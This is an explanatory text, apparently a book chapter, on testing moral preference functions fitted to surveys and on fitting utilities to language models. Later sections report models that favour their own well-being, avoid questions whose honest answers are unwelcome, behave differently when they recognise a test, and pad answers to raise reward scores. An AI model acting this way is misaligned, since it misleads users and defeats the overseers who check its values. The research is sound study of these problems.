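In verification, engineers take people's answers as given. But the same people might answer differently next week, after watching a video of the scene, or when somebody could really get hurt. They may also have had reasons that the survey could not record.

### Would people give the same answers again?

In the larger of two experiments in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 52 people repeatedly decided which of two patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 cases, and six cases came back twice in every session with the patients and attributes in a new order. People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in the three easy cases, but departed from it 12% to 14% of the time in the three contested ones. Only five people answered all six cases the same way every time.

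In the contested cases, answers that differed from the person's usual one took a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for answers that matched, so haste does not explain the changes. People also changed their answers more often when their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. A logit model predicts this pattern even for someone whose weights never change, because patients with nearly equal scores are almost equally likely to be chosen.

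To find out whether the weights changed too, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. These are the results for their linear model:

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 83% |
| Simulated person with a fixed rule, different sessions | 89% |
| Different people | 78% |

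The finding that people seem to agree with themselves hardly more than with strangers exaggerates their inconsistency, because each same-person model used the answers from one session, while the models of different people used all their sessions. Sixty answers leave a lot of error in the weights. Models of the simulated person disagreed with each other 11% of the time, even though that person always gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer and used the other attributes only to break ties. If real people's rules are about as easy to estimate, their inconsistency accounts for only about 7 of the 17 percentage points of disagreement.

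In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions and fitted models to each person. On average, people changed 6% to 20% of their answers, depending on the case. For 153 people, both the answers and the fitted models were relatively unstable, while 147 people were stable in both respects. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can match two contradictory answers to the same question. But for the unstable group, errors also tended to increase with the number of questions since the model was fitted, which random mistakes in people's answers would not cause on their own.

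Many people with stable answers gradually relied on fewer attributes. If they did so because they were tired, a machine should follow their earlier answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone which explanation is right and need to ask people for their reasons.

For a function fitted to a whole population, random changes in people's answers matter less than a shift of many people in the same direction, because random changes largely cancel out and mainly affect the scale of the weights. The two kidney studies covered days or weeks, while a car may stay on the road for fifteen years. In 2019, Elands and colleagues took as one of their models a choice study of such a shift, in German attitudes to sheltering refugees. Anyone who repeats a survey years later will also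 need to know how much people's answers vary within a fortnight. If 13% of a person's answers differ from their usual ones anyway, the same figure after five years is no evidence that the person's values have changed.

### Drawings and animations

In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed 103 people black-and-white drawings of traffic situations and another 101 3D animations of the same situations. Most participants were students. Both groups also read a short description and rated the relevance of ten attributes from 1 to 5, as in the earlier rating study.

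The animations raised the rating of physical harm in non-critical situations from 3.58 to 3.77 and that of moral responsibility in critical ones from 3.12 to 3.55. The rating of damage to the car in non-critical situations fell from 3.81 to 3.11. Gros and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards utilitarian thinking, in which people care more about reducing harm and less about property. Some results fit this interpretation less well, as the rating of social status was also higher with the animations, and so was that of damage to the car in critical situations, though not significantly.

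A simpler explanation for part of the shift is that the animations made the scenes look more dangerous, which would lead people to rate physical harm as more relevant even if their values were the same. When a scene was meant to be non-critical, 60% of those who saw drawings recognised this, compared with 50% of those who saw animations. The study also cannot show which feature of the animations mattered, because they differed from the drawings in movement, colour, depth and detail, and the researchers tested the two groups about a year apart.

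The choice experiment behind the vehicle function used only text, since six attributes are easier to describe than to draw. Some participants wrote that they would have been more confident if they could have seen the situation. But every format affects how noticeable each attribute is. An animation makes a child's age obvious and moderate psychological distress almost invisible, while a table gives both the same space. Researchers could present the same choice tasks in both formats, estimate a set of weights from each, and compare the resulting decisions. If the car would brake under one set and swerve under the other, the survey does not settle what it should do in that case.

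### When the consequences are real

Gros and colleagues consider it crucial to check their function against real behaviour or realistic simulations. Virtual reality is one way to get closer to real behaviour. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* cites work by Francis and colleagues in which people endorsed utilitarian decisions more in virtual reality than when they only watched. A survey might therefore understate how willing people are to sacrifice one person to save several. But nobody gets hurt in virtual reality either, so it remains unknown how much people's choices there differ from those they would make in a real emergency.

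Behaviour is also a doubtful standard. In virtual reality, a participant usually plays the driver or a pedestrian. Gros and colleagues chose animations instead, partly because they wanted to know what people think a car should do rather than what they would do themselves. Someone who freezes at the wheel or swerves to save his own life has not shown that cars should do the same. If his behaviour contradicts his survey answer, the answer may still be the better guide.

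For everyday trade-offs, real choices are more informative and easier to collect. Suppose the earlier respondent, whose answers put the weight of travel time between 0.27 and 0.33, is offered the same two roads in a real car and keeps choosing the main road even when the back road's time score is 4. This implies a weight above 0.33. It may have been too easy to sound patient in the survey. But the passenger's choices still mainly show what he wants for himself, while the safety weight also protects people on the pavement who have no say in the route.

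### Judging a decision and judging the machine

How researchers phrase a question can change the result even if the facts, format and stakes stay the same. In *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* (Caro-Burnett and Kaneko, 2021), respondents in several countries gave one to five stars to 15 decisions in which a driver had hit one set of people to spare another. Some read that the driver was human, others that it was an AI. On average, the ratings showed no bias against the AI.

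The researchers then asked whether experienced drivers, or AI, should be allowed to make ethical decisions at all. This time people were more negative about AI. The gap depended on the wording. When the question did not explicitly tell people to set aside society's views, they gave some weight to what they believed others wanted. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko therefore regard the ratings of particular decisions as the better measure of individual preferences.

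Both measures matter for validating a goal function. The public may approve of each decision but still refuse to let a machine make it, and what people think their neighbours will tolerate affects whether a law lasts. The ratings also have a problem, because only about 65% of participants consistently disapproved in the three cases where the driver had hit three people to spare one or two of the same age group. In early interviews, some participants said they had misunderstood the task, and more admitted to answering untruthfully because they feared that someone was monitoring them.

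A second experiment looked at how a government introduces such cars. Among people who were initially opposed, voting in a fictional referendum improved their view of the AI's decisions, even though the proposal always won. Their view worsened when they were told that the government had simply decided. Acceptance therefore depends partly on who adopted the function and how, and adjusting the weights cannot change that.

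### Reasons that a weight leaves out

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews about the thinking behind choices like those in the kidney surveys. The researchers asked 20 Americans which facts about a patient should matter, then had them choose between patients and explain why.

Half of the respondents did not value attributes linearly. Some considered only whether a patient had children, not how many. Others cared about time on the waiting list only from about five years, because they had learned that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Suppose a linear function gives one point for every year of waiting. A patient who has waited four years then leads one who has waited one year by 3 points, although a respondent with the five-year threshold would see no difference between their waiting times. If the second patient is ahead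 by 2 points on everything else, the function wrongly picks the first.

Preference functions like those of Aliman and Kester can include a threshold once researchers know about it. People who give the same attribute the same weight for different reasons are a harder problem. Some participants counted heavy drinking against a patient because they feared the new kidney would fail. Others thought that patients who had ignored warnings should bear the consequences. Choice tasks cannot separate these two groups if every drinker described in the survey has the same prospects. But if a new treatment made the transplant equally safe for drinkers, the first group would want the weight removed and the second would want to keep it.

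Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the conversation, and six expressed doubt about their decisions, some of whom said that more information might change their minds. An ordinary choice task would have recorded all of their choices as firm.

Interviews do not directly reveal how people decide, however. People may decide by intuition and find a reason afterwards, and 20 interviews are too few to show how common any way of thinking is. Interviews are most useful for identifying which thresholds, exceptions and reasons a larger experiment should test. They can also help explain a bad prediction, which would otherwise just be counted as part of the error term.

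### Testing whether people accept the decisions

Gros and colleagues plan to show people simulated decisions made with their function and the reasons for them, such as which attributes took priority. Participants would judge whether the decisions match their ethical expectations. If many people object to how the car treats responsibility, for example, the researchers might add an interaction or a new attribute to the function. They do not appear to have published results from such a test.

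It makes sense to ask people whether they would accept a function's decisions, as well as which decisions they prefer. Participants in the vehicle experiment often disagreed, so no function could give everyone the decision they would have made. But people can accept a decision they would not have made, as voters do when their candidate loses. Ethical Turing tests, which compare a machine's answers with an ethicist's, would not distinguish acceptance from preference.

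A high acceptance rate can also mislead, because a fluent explanation may make almost anything sound reasonable. Researchers can check for this by showing some participants the opposite decisions with equally good reasons. If 75% accepted the function's decisions and 70% accepted the opposite ones, for example, researchers could attribute at most 5 percentage points of the acceptance to the decisions themselves. A third group could see the decisions without reasons, which would show how much of the acceptance comes from the explanation.

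As in verification, both the participants and the situations should be new. Researchers also need to say beforehand what would count as failure, because otherwise they could find 60% acceptance and call it encouraging. For example, they might require average acceptance of at least 75%, with no decision that most people in any age group reject.

The number of situations tested also matters. If a panel rejects none of 300 decisions sampled at random from ordinary driving, researchers can be 95% confident that it would reject fewer than 1% of such decisions. At a rate just under 1%, a car that makes 100 of these decisions a day would still make nearly one unacceptable decision daily. Rare emergencies would hardly appear in the sample, so they need a separate test.

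After deployment, researchers can ask about decisions the cars have made. They should keep some of the old questions so they can tell a change in public opinion from a change in the cars. They should also survey people who don't ride in the cars, because passengers who dislike how a car behaves will stop using it, and a survey of the remaining passengers would show satisfaction rising.

### The four feedback loops

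*A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (2024), by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues including Kester and Elands, proposes four connected loops for organising this kind of checking over a machine's whole life. Its example is a military base in a city where attackers drive cars full of explosives at the gate. The commander has installed rapid-fire guns that can stop a vehicle but might also hit bystanders, and a guard might pick the wrong target.

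| Loop | What people do in it | At the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Set laws, policies and principles | Review the weapon under existing rules |
| Design | Divide tasks and responsibilities, and turn values into requirements | Specify the guard's controls and what happens if the system fails |
| Development | Build the system, train its users, verify and validate it | Build the guns and train the guards |
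| Operation | Set the system up for a particular deployment, use it and review the results | Define the target zone and monitor incidents |

Each loop sets limits for the faster loops inside it and receives feedback from them. If the guns hit a bystander, the army might train the guards differently, redesign the controls or reconsider the principles under which it allowed the guns.

An ethical goal function belongs to the first three loops. Heijnen and colleagues class it among the slow methods of control, which take more than a day to affect what the machine does. Somebody at the gate therefore needs a faster method, such as taking over the guns. Heijnen and colleagues also want to prevent developers from deciding for themselves how a moral value should affect the machine, and to have them report back when a requirement turns out to be technically impossible.

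The loop remains a proposal. Heijnen and colleagues illustrate it with the gate scenario but report no trial, and they note that methods for setting up a system for a particular deployment are still lacking. Committees and debates are established ways to govern, but they are often one-off. Gros and colleagues want to use the same loop for cars. So far, their experiment has supplied weights for the design loop, but there has been no feedback from operation.

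Heijnen and colleagues acknowledge some obstacles. People may lack the time or money to take part, may fear that others will co-opt them, and often find it hard to put their values into words. The loop also relies on a willingness to cooperate that is rare in practice, and it has no rule for when feedback should change the function. After an accident, some people will demand a higher weight on safety and others will call it bad luck. A measure of success fixed in advance would at least give both groups something to check. The measure should also come with a statement of who has to act on a bad result and how soon, since an incident takes seconds and a change in the law may take years.

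### Can a survey show what is right?

A goal function can pass every test described so far and still be unjust. This would happen in a society whose members share a prejudice against some minority, give the same answers every year and in every format, and act accordingly. Nearly all of them would approve of the machine's decisions and reasons when shown them.

David Hume complained that writers move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step, and the same objection applies to a goal function fitted to people's choices. If a survey finds that most people would spare the younger person, it follows that a car should do so only with a further premise, for instance that cars should do what most people prefer. A survey can't establish that premise, because asking people whether they accept it only produces another fact about people. Gros and colleagues call augmented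 utilitarianism non-normative, but using the weights to decide what a car does means treating them as a guide to what is right.

Defenders of choice experiments can take the missing premise from the democratic argument that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. On this view, a survey informs a legislature rather than discovering the right weights, and the legislature's decision has authority in the way a tax law does. Citizens can think a tax rate mistaken and still recognise parliament's right to set it. This is a good answer to the question of who may decide, which the referendum experiment suggests people care about. But it does not make the prejudiced society's function just, so a democracy also needs rights that majorities cannot vote away, and those rights need a separate justification.

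Another reply uses what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people start with judgements about particular cases and with general principles, and revise whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. Choice data then provide a starting point that people can overrule. For example, the fitted vehicle function penalises a minor traffic infraction more harshly than a moderate one. Hardly anyone would defend this, so those weights should change. Age is harder, because participants tended to favour the young but often had ethical objections to doing so. A person who notices this conflict has to give up the principle or the judgement, or find a distinction that lets them keep both.

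This is closer to moral reasoning than curve fitting is, and showing people the function's decisions and reasons could be a first step towards it. But two thoughtful people may each reach a consistent view and still disagree, and a prejudice can be consistent too. Reflection exposes a prejudice only if it conflicts with another of the person's beliefs, such as that everyone deserves equal protection.

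A third reply is that the machine should follow the preferences people would have with more knowledge, more time and less bias. Elands and colleagues similarly want a machine to decide as qualified people would with enough time and information. This reply also fits the view of Keswani and colleagues that a machine should follow changes in preference that come from reflection and ignore those from fatigue. If the prejudice rests on false beliefs about the minority, better information might remove it.

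The difficulty is that deciding which conditions are better is partly a moral judgement. Most people would agree that respondents should know the facts and be awake. It is less clear whether they should be calm or feel the horror of a crash, or whether they should forget their own interests. Gros and colleagues compare the viewpoint of someone watching an animation with Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. But someone watching an animation of a car approaching an old man still knows their own age, which the veil would hide.

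Researchers can test part of this reply. They could give randomly chosen respondents accurate information, extra time or a discussion with people the decision would affect, then compare their weights with everyone else's. If all three conditions moved the weights in the same direction, that would be a reason to prefer the resulting weights, at least for anyone who accepts that these conditions improve judgement. If they moved the weights in different directions, researchers would need a moral argument for choosing between the conditions.

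## Language models trained on, answering and measured by choice tasks

Developers and researchers also use the statistics behind choice experiments to build and study language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers train the models on people's choices between responses. Some researchers have models answer surveys in place of people, and others fit utilities to the models' own choices. Fitted utilities could help inspectors verify the values of a machine that learned them from examples, because such a machine has no formula to read.

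### A logit with a neural network inside

A language model first learns to predict text. In a common form of further training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these picks to fit a reward model, which can score any response, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. During this training, the reward model serves as the goal function.

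Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that someone prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

This is the formula for the Dutch road schemes, with $r$ in place of $V$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it a binary logit, and developers also fit it by maximum likelihood. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives it from the same assumption about random errors.

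The models differ in how they calculate the score. For a road scheme, $V$ is the sum of four changes, each multiplied by its own weight. In a reward model, a neural network turns the request and the response into a long list of numbers, and a final step turns that list into a score. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the final step is a weighted sum, so the score still has attributes and weights, though the attributes are learned in training and have no names.

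The advantage is that nobody has to list in advance every attribute that makes an answer good, which would be practically impossible for all the questions a user might ask. A network can also learn thresholds and interactions that a weighted sum would miss.

But a reward model's weights can't be interpreted individually. The model has no age weight that a legislator could set to zero, as they could in the vehicle function, and dividing one weight by another doesn't show how much of one attribute the model would trade for another.

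The comparisons also lack an experimental design. In a choice experiment, researchers vary the attributes separately so they can distinguish the effect of each. Developers usually just compare the responses a language model produces. If longer responses in the data also tend to be more accurate, people's choices may not show which quality they liked, and the reward model may score responses higher for being long. The language model can then raise its score by padding its answers.

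### What pooled comparisons hide

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, so poorer students miss information they need.

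As a hypothetical example, suppose 80% of the students are richer, and the information takes 1 point from each richer student and gives 20 points to each poorer one. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the information out, so its logit score is $\ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$ relative to leaving it out.

More comparisons would not help. If the poorer students gained only 2 points, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4, but every student would still choose the same option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average utilities from such comparisons.

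They also prove that freely fitted scores match the Borda rule, as described earlier, for any hidden context, including annotators who follow different instructions or are inconsistent. The Borda order agrees with the average utilities if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. The grant violates this condition because it matters a great deal to a few people and very little to the rest.

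A well-known training data set contains hidden context of this kind. People picked the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They tested how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one when the request was a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

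| Training data and method | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, cautious ranking | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses their remedy. The model estimates a range of possible scores for each response, and a wide range suggests that people were judging by different standards. Ranking responses by the bottom of their range penalises those that are very good by one standard and very bad by another. This roughly halves the failures but slightly reduces accuracy. Where developers know which standard each annotator was using, keeping the two kinds of comparison separate would be simpler.

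Later work has borrowed more tools from choice modelling. *MiCRo* (2025) uses latent classes, each with its own reward function. *MixDPO* (2026) uses a mixed logit in which the strength of preferences varies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that give each annotator a separate consistency parameter, which choice modellers call the scale.

If only the scale varies, annotators can be more or less careful, but they all have the same ranking. Such a model would not represent the poorer students, whose ranking is the opposite of the majority's. Latent classes could represent them, but somebody would still have to decide how much each class counts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the same problem remains in direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model without a separate reward model.

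An assistant that works for one person can avoid pooling different people's preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made decisions on people's behalf, guided either by their past choices or by instructions they had written. Past choices worked better overall, largely because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. This supports using choice tasks, although the advantage varied a lot between people.

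### Language models in place of respondents

A language model can answer thousands of choice tasks in an afternoon, so it is a tempting substitute for a survey sample. Parashar and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge for a similar reason. Several studies have since checked how closely language models' answers resemble people's.

Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, repeated six published choice experiments on political subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. They gave five language models the demographic details of each original participant and the tasks that person had seen. The models usually predicted correctly whether a level made people more or less likely to choose an option, but they were much worse at predicting by how much. Their typical error often exceeded 5 percentage points, the median effect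 size in a review of 15 such experiments. No model met the researchers' standard for predicting individual choices, and estimates often differed more between models than sampling error would explain.

The models did pass a test of how often each level appeared among the chosen options, but the test is lenient. Suppose an attribute has two equally common levels, and people choose the first 70% of the time while a model chooses it 30% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but the distance between them is $\sqrt{0.7} - \sqrt{0.3} = 0.29$, just under the limit of 0.3.

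Hung and colleagues deliberately used older and cheaper models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer ones may do better. But the published results may have been in the models' training data, which should have made the task easier.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models kidney allocation tasks that people had answered in earlier studies. The models agreed with people when one patient was better on every attribute, but often disagreed when the attributes conflicted. Most people put a patient's age before drinking habits, while many models did the reverse. Two versions of DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, regardless of health and drinking habits. In the most contested cases, models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, and people gave more to time on the waiting list.

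The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 tasks, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers over repeated runs (3% for GPT-4o). In a single task with these shares, a logit would estimate a score difference of 1.6 for people and 3.5 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's weights would look more than twice as strong. A latent class model fitted to such uniform answers could easily miss groups among real people. The models rarely chose the option to flip a coin, which people chose much more often.

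After training on 3,960 choices by 132 people, the best of four language models predicted 77% of the same people's other choices, up from 58%. A decision tree, a much simpler statistical method, reached 78% with the same data. The language model was therefore no more accurate than the decision tree, and training it still required the human survey.

Larger models come closer to average human preferences, but slowly. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 dilemmas each and measured how far their preferences on the nine Moral Machine factors were from the human average. The distance fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, a model would have to be about a thousand times as large to halve the distance. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to the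 human average, especially the smaller ones.

It is unclear how much a legislator should welcome this. The human average comes from self-selected visitors making forced choices, and it includes the preference for high-status characters that people rejected when they could state a policy directly. A model that began to treat characters of different status more equally would match the benchmark less closely.

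Initial tests in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) failed because the models often refused to answer Moral Machine dilemmas. *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) reports that on a less sensitive topic, home heating, the best model matched people's survey answers 77% of the time on average. A conventional mixed logit helped to improve the prompts, so this simulation also relied on human data.

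Simulated respondents are most useful before the real survey. They can reveal a confusing task or supply rough priors for a D-efficient design, where a bad guess mainly reduces precision. They are a poor source for the final weights of an ethical goal function, even if their accuracy improves, because predicting people's answers does not give those people a say in the result.

### Fitting utilities to a model's own choices

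Researchers can also drop the human roles and treat the model itself as the respondent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers asked most questions ten times, presented each pair in both orders, and used earlier answers to choose later pairs.

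They then fitted a random utility model in the tradition of Thurstone. Each outcome $i$ has an average utility $m_i$ and a variance $v_i$. The model chooses outcome $i$ over outcome $j$ with probability

$$P_{ij} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_i - m_j}{\sqrt{v_i + v_j}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$, which comes from the normal curve, turns the fraction into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the probability is 84%. This model estimates a separate score for every outcome, whereas the vehicle function builds each score from attributes.

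More capable models gave more coherent answers. The fitted utilities predicted their choices better, and fewer of their choices formed cycles, in which a model picks $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle.

The most striking results were exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ people from each country:

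$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. Its own well-being also had a higher fitted utility than that of a middle-class American.

The logarithm makes such rates sensitive to small errors, so the direction of a preference is easier to trust than the exact number. If $a$ is 1 for both countries and $b$ is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life equals $e^{2.3}$, or about ten, American lives. If the gap in $b$ were 1.6, the rate would be about five.

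Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities by training a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. Another language model simulated the citizens, using profiles drawn largely from census data. The experiment shows that training can move a model's choices towards a target, but this target has the weaknesses of any simulated survey.

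### Wording, order and indifference

The main objection to these utilities is that they may reflect the questionnaire more than the model. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by translating the questions into six other languages, rephrasing them, adding typos, changing the option labels and placing the questions after long passages of computer code. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes, but the checks covered only GPT-4o and its smaller version.

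*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports less reassuring results. Translating the prompts for its 18 value dilemmas into English shifted eight models' choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average and changed each model's preferred option in two to six dilemmas. The comparison between two Claude models stayed the same. The two findings are compatible because utilities can remain correlated across hundreds of very different outcomes while close decisions flip. A goal function's exact weights matter in those close decisions.

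The order of the options can also affect a model's answers. When a model has no clear preference, it may pick "A" every time, whatever "A" contains. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because utilities fit much better after they average the results from both orders. But averaging would improve the fit whatever caused the pattern. It gives 50% both for a model that always picks the first option and for one that picks at random, although the two behave differently in use, where options normally appear in only one order.

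An alternative is to estimate position bias along with the preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) adds a constant for position to the Bradley–Terry model. In several of the 20 language models it tested, the constant was large enough that putting an option in the favoured position raised its chance of being picked over an equally attractive one from 50% to at least 76%. A constant of that size would also raise a less attractive option's chance from 36% to 64%. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) also found order effects in every model it tested, and could not fit a multinomial logit to the smaller models' choices.

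Forced choices may also create preferences where there are none. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. Between 48% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. Dropping the neutral answers made the rest better predictors of forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, since few firm choices remained. The comparison of lives is worth repeating with these options, to see how much of the ten-to-one rate remains.

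Wang and colleagues made the choices more consequential by having each model do the task it picked. Their sample included GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. More capable models again chose more consistently when picking questions to answer. For workplace tasks, that trend largely disappeared after the researchers excluded models with a strong habit of choosing by an option's position. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. All else being equal, the pooled effect would lower the chance of picking such a question from 50% to about 14%. Probably nobody intended this preference, and an inspector would want to know about it before using the model as an adviser.

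### Comparing a machine with the survey

The same technique could help verify a machine whose values are hidden in a neural network. Inspectors would give the machine the same choice tasks that people answered, fit the same model to its answers, and compare the results with the goal function the legislature adopted. If the legislature had set the age weights to zero, the machine's should be zero too, even if the public's were not. A machine with an explicit formula does not need this test, because inspectors can read its weights directly.

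Comparisons between a machine and people should use ratios of weights, because a machine may answer much more consistently, which would make all its estimated weights larger. A machine whose weights were all three times those of the Dutch commuters would still make the same trade-offs.

A machine does not get tired, so inspectors can ask it far more questions than they could ask a person. They can repeat each task in both orders, in several wordings and with a neutral option, and treat any weight that changes with the wording as unreliable. They can also test the combinations that the human survey left out and check whether the machine's answers agree with the adopted function. A mismatch that persists across all these checks is good evidence of a fault.

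A match is weaker evidence. It shows that the machine's answers to these tasks imply the intended trade-offs, which would rule out some serious training errors. But the machine could have learned the published survey results without using them elsewhere. Wang and colleagues note that recent models often recognise when they are being tested, so their answers may differ from their behaviour in use. Two machines that give the same answers about tax changes of €300 can also give different answers about €3,000, as two models of the commuters did.

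Utilities that predict a model's choices well may have little influence on its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven language models and predicted 94% of their held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which the winning entry would bring about an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Blinded judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better work, since what they wrote after a direct appeal to try hard won 77% of comparisons.

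This result mainly weakens the idea that fitted utilities are goals a model pursues whenever it can. It matters less for a machine whose job is to choose between options, because that job resembles the survey. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects on task performance. How well the utilities predict what a model does therefore has to be tested for each kind of behaviour.

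Inspectors could test a car in a driving simulator that presents the same trade-offs as the survey, fit a second set of weights to how it drives, and compare them with the weights fitted to its answers. If safety far outweighs travel time only in the weights from its answers, the weights from its driving are the better guide to how it will behave on the road.
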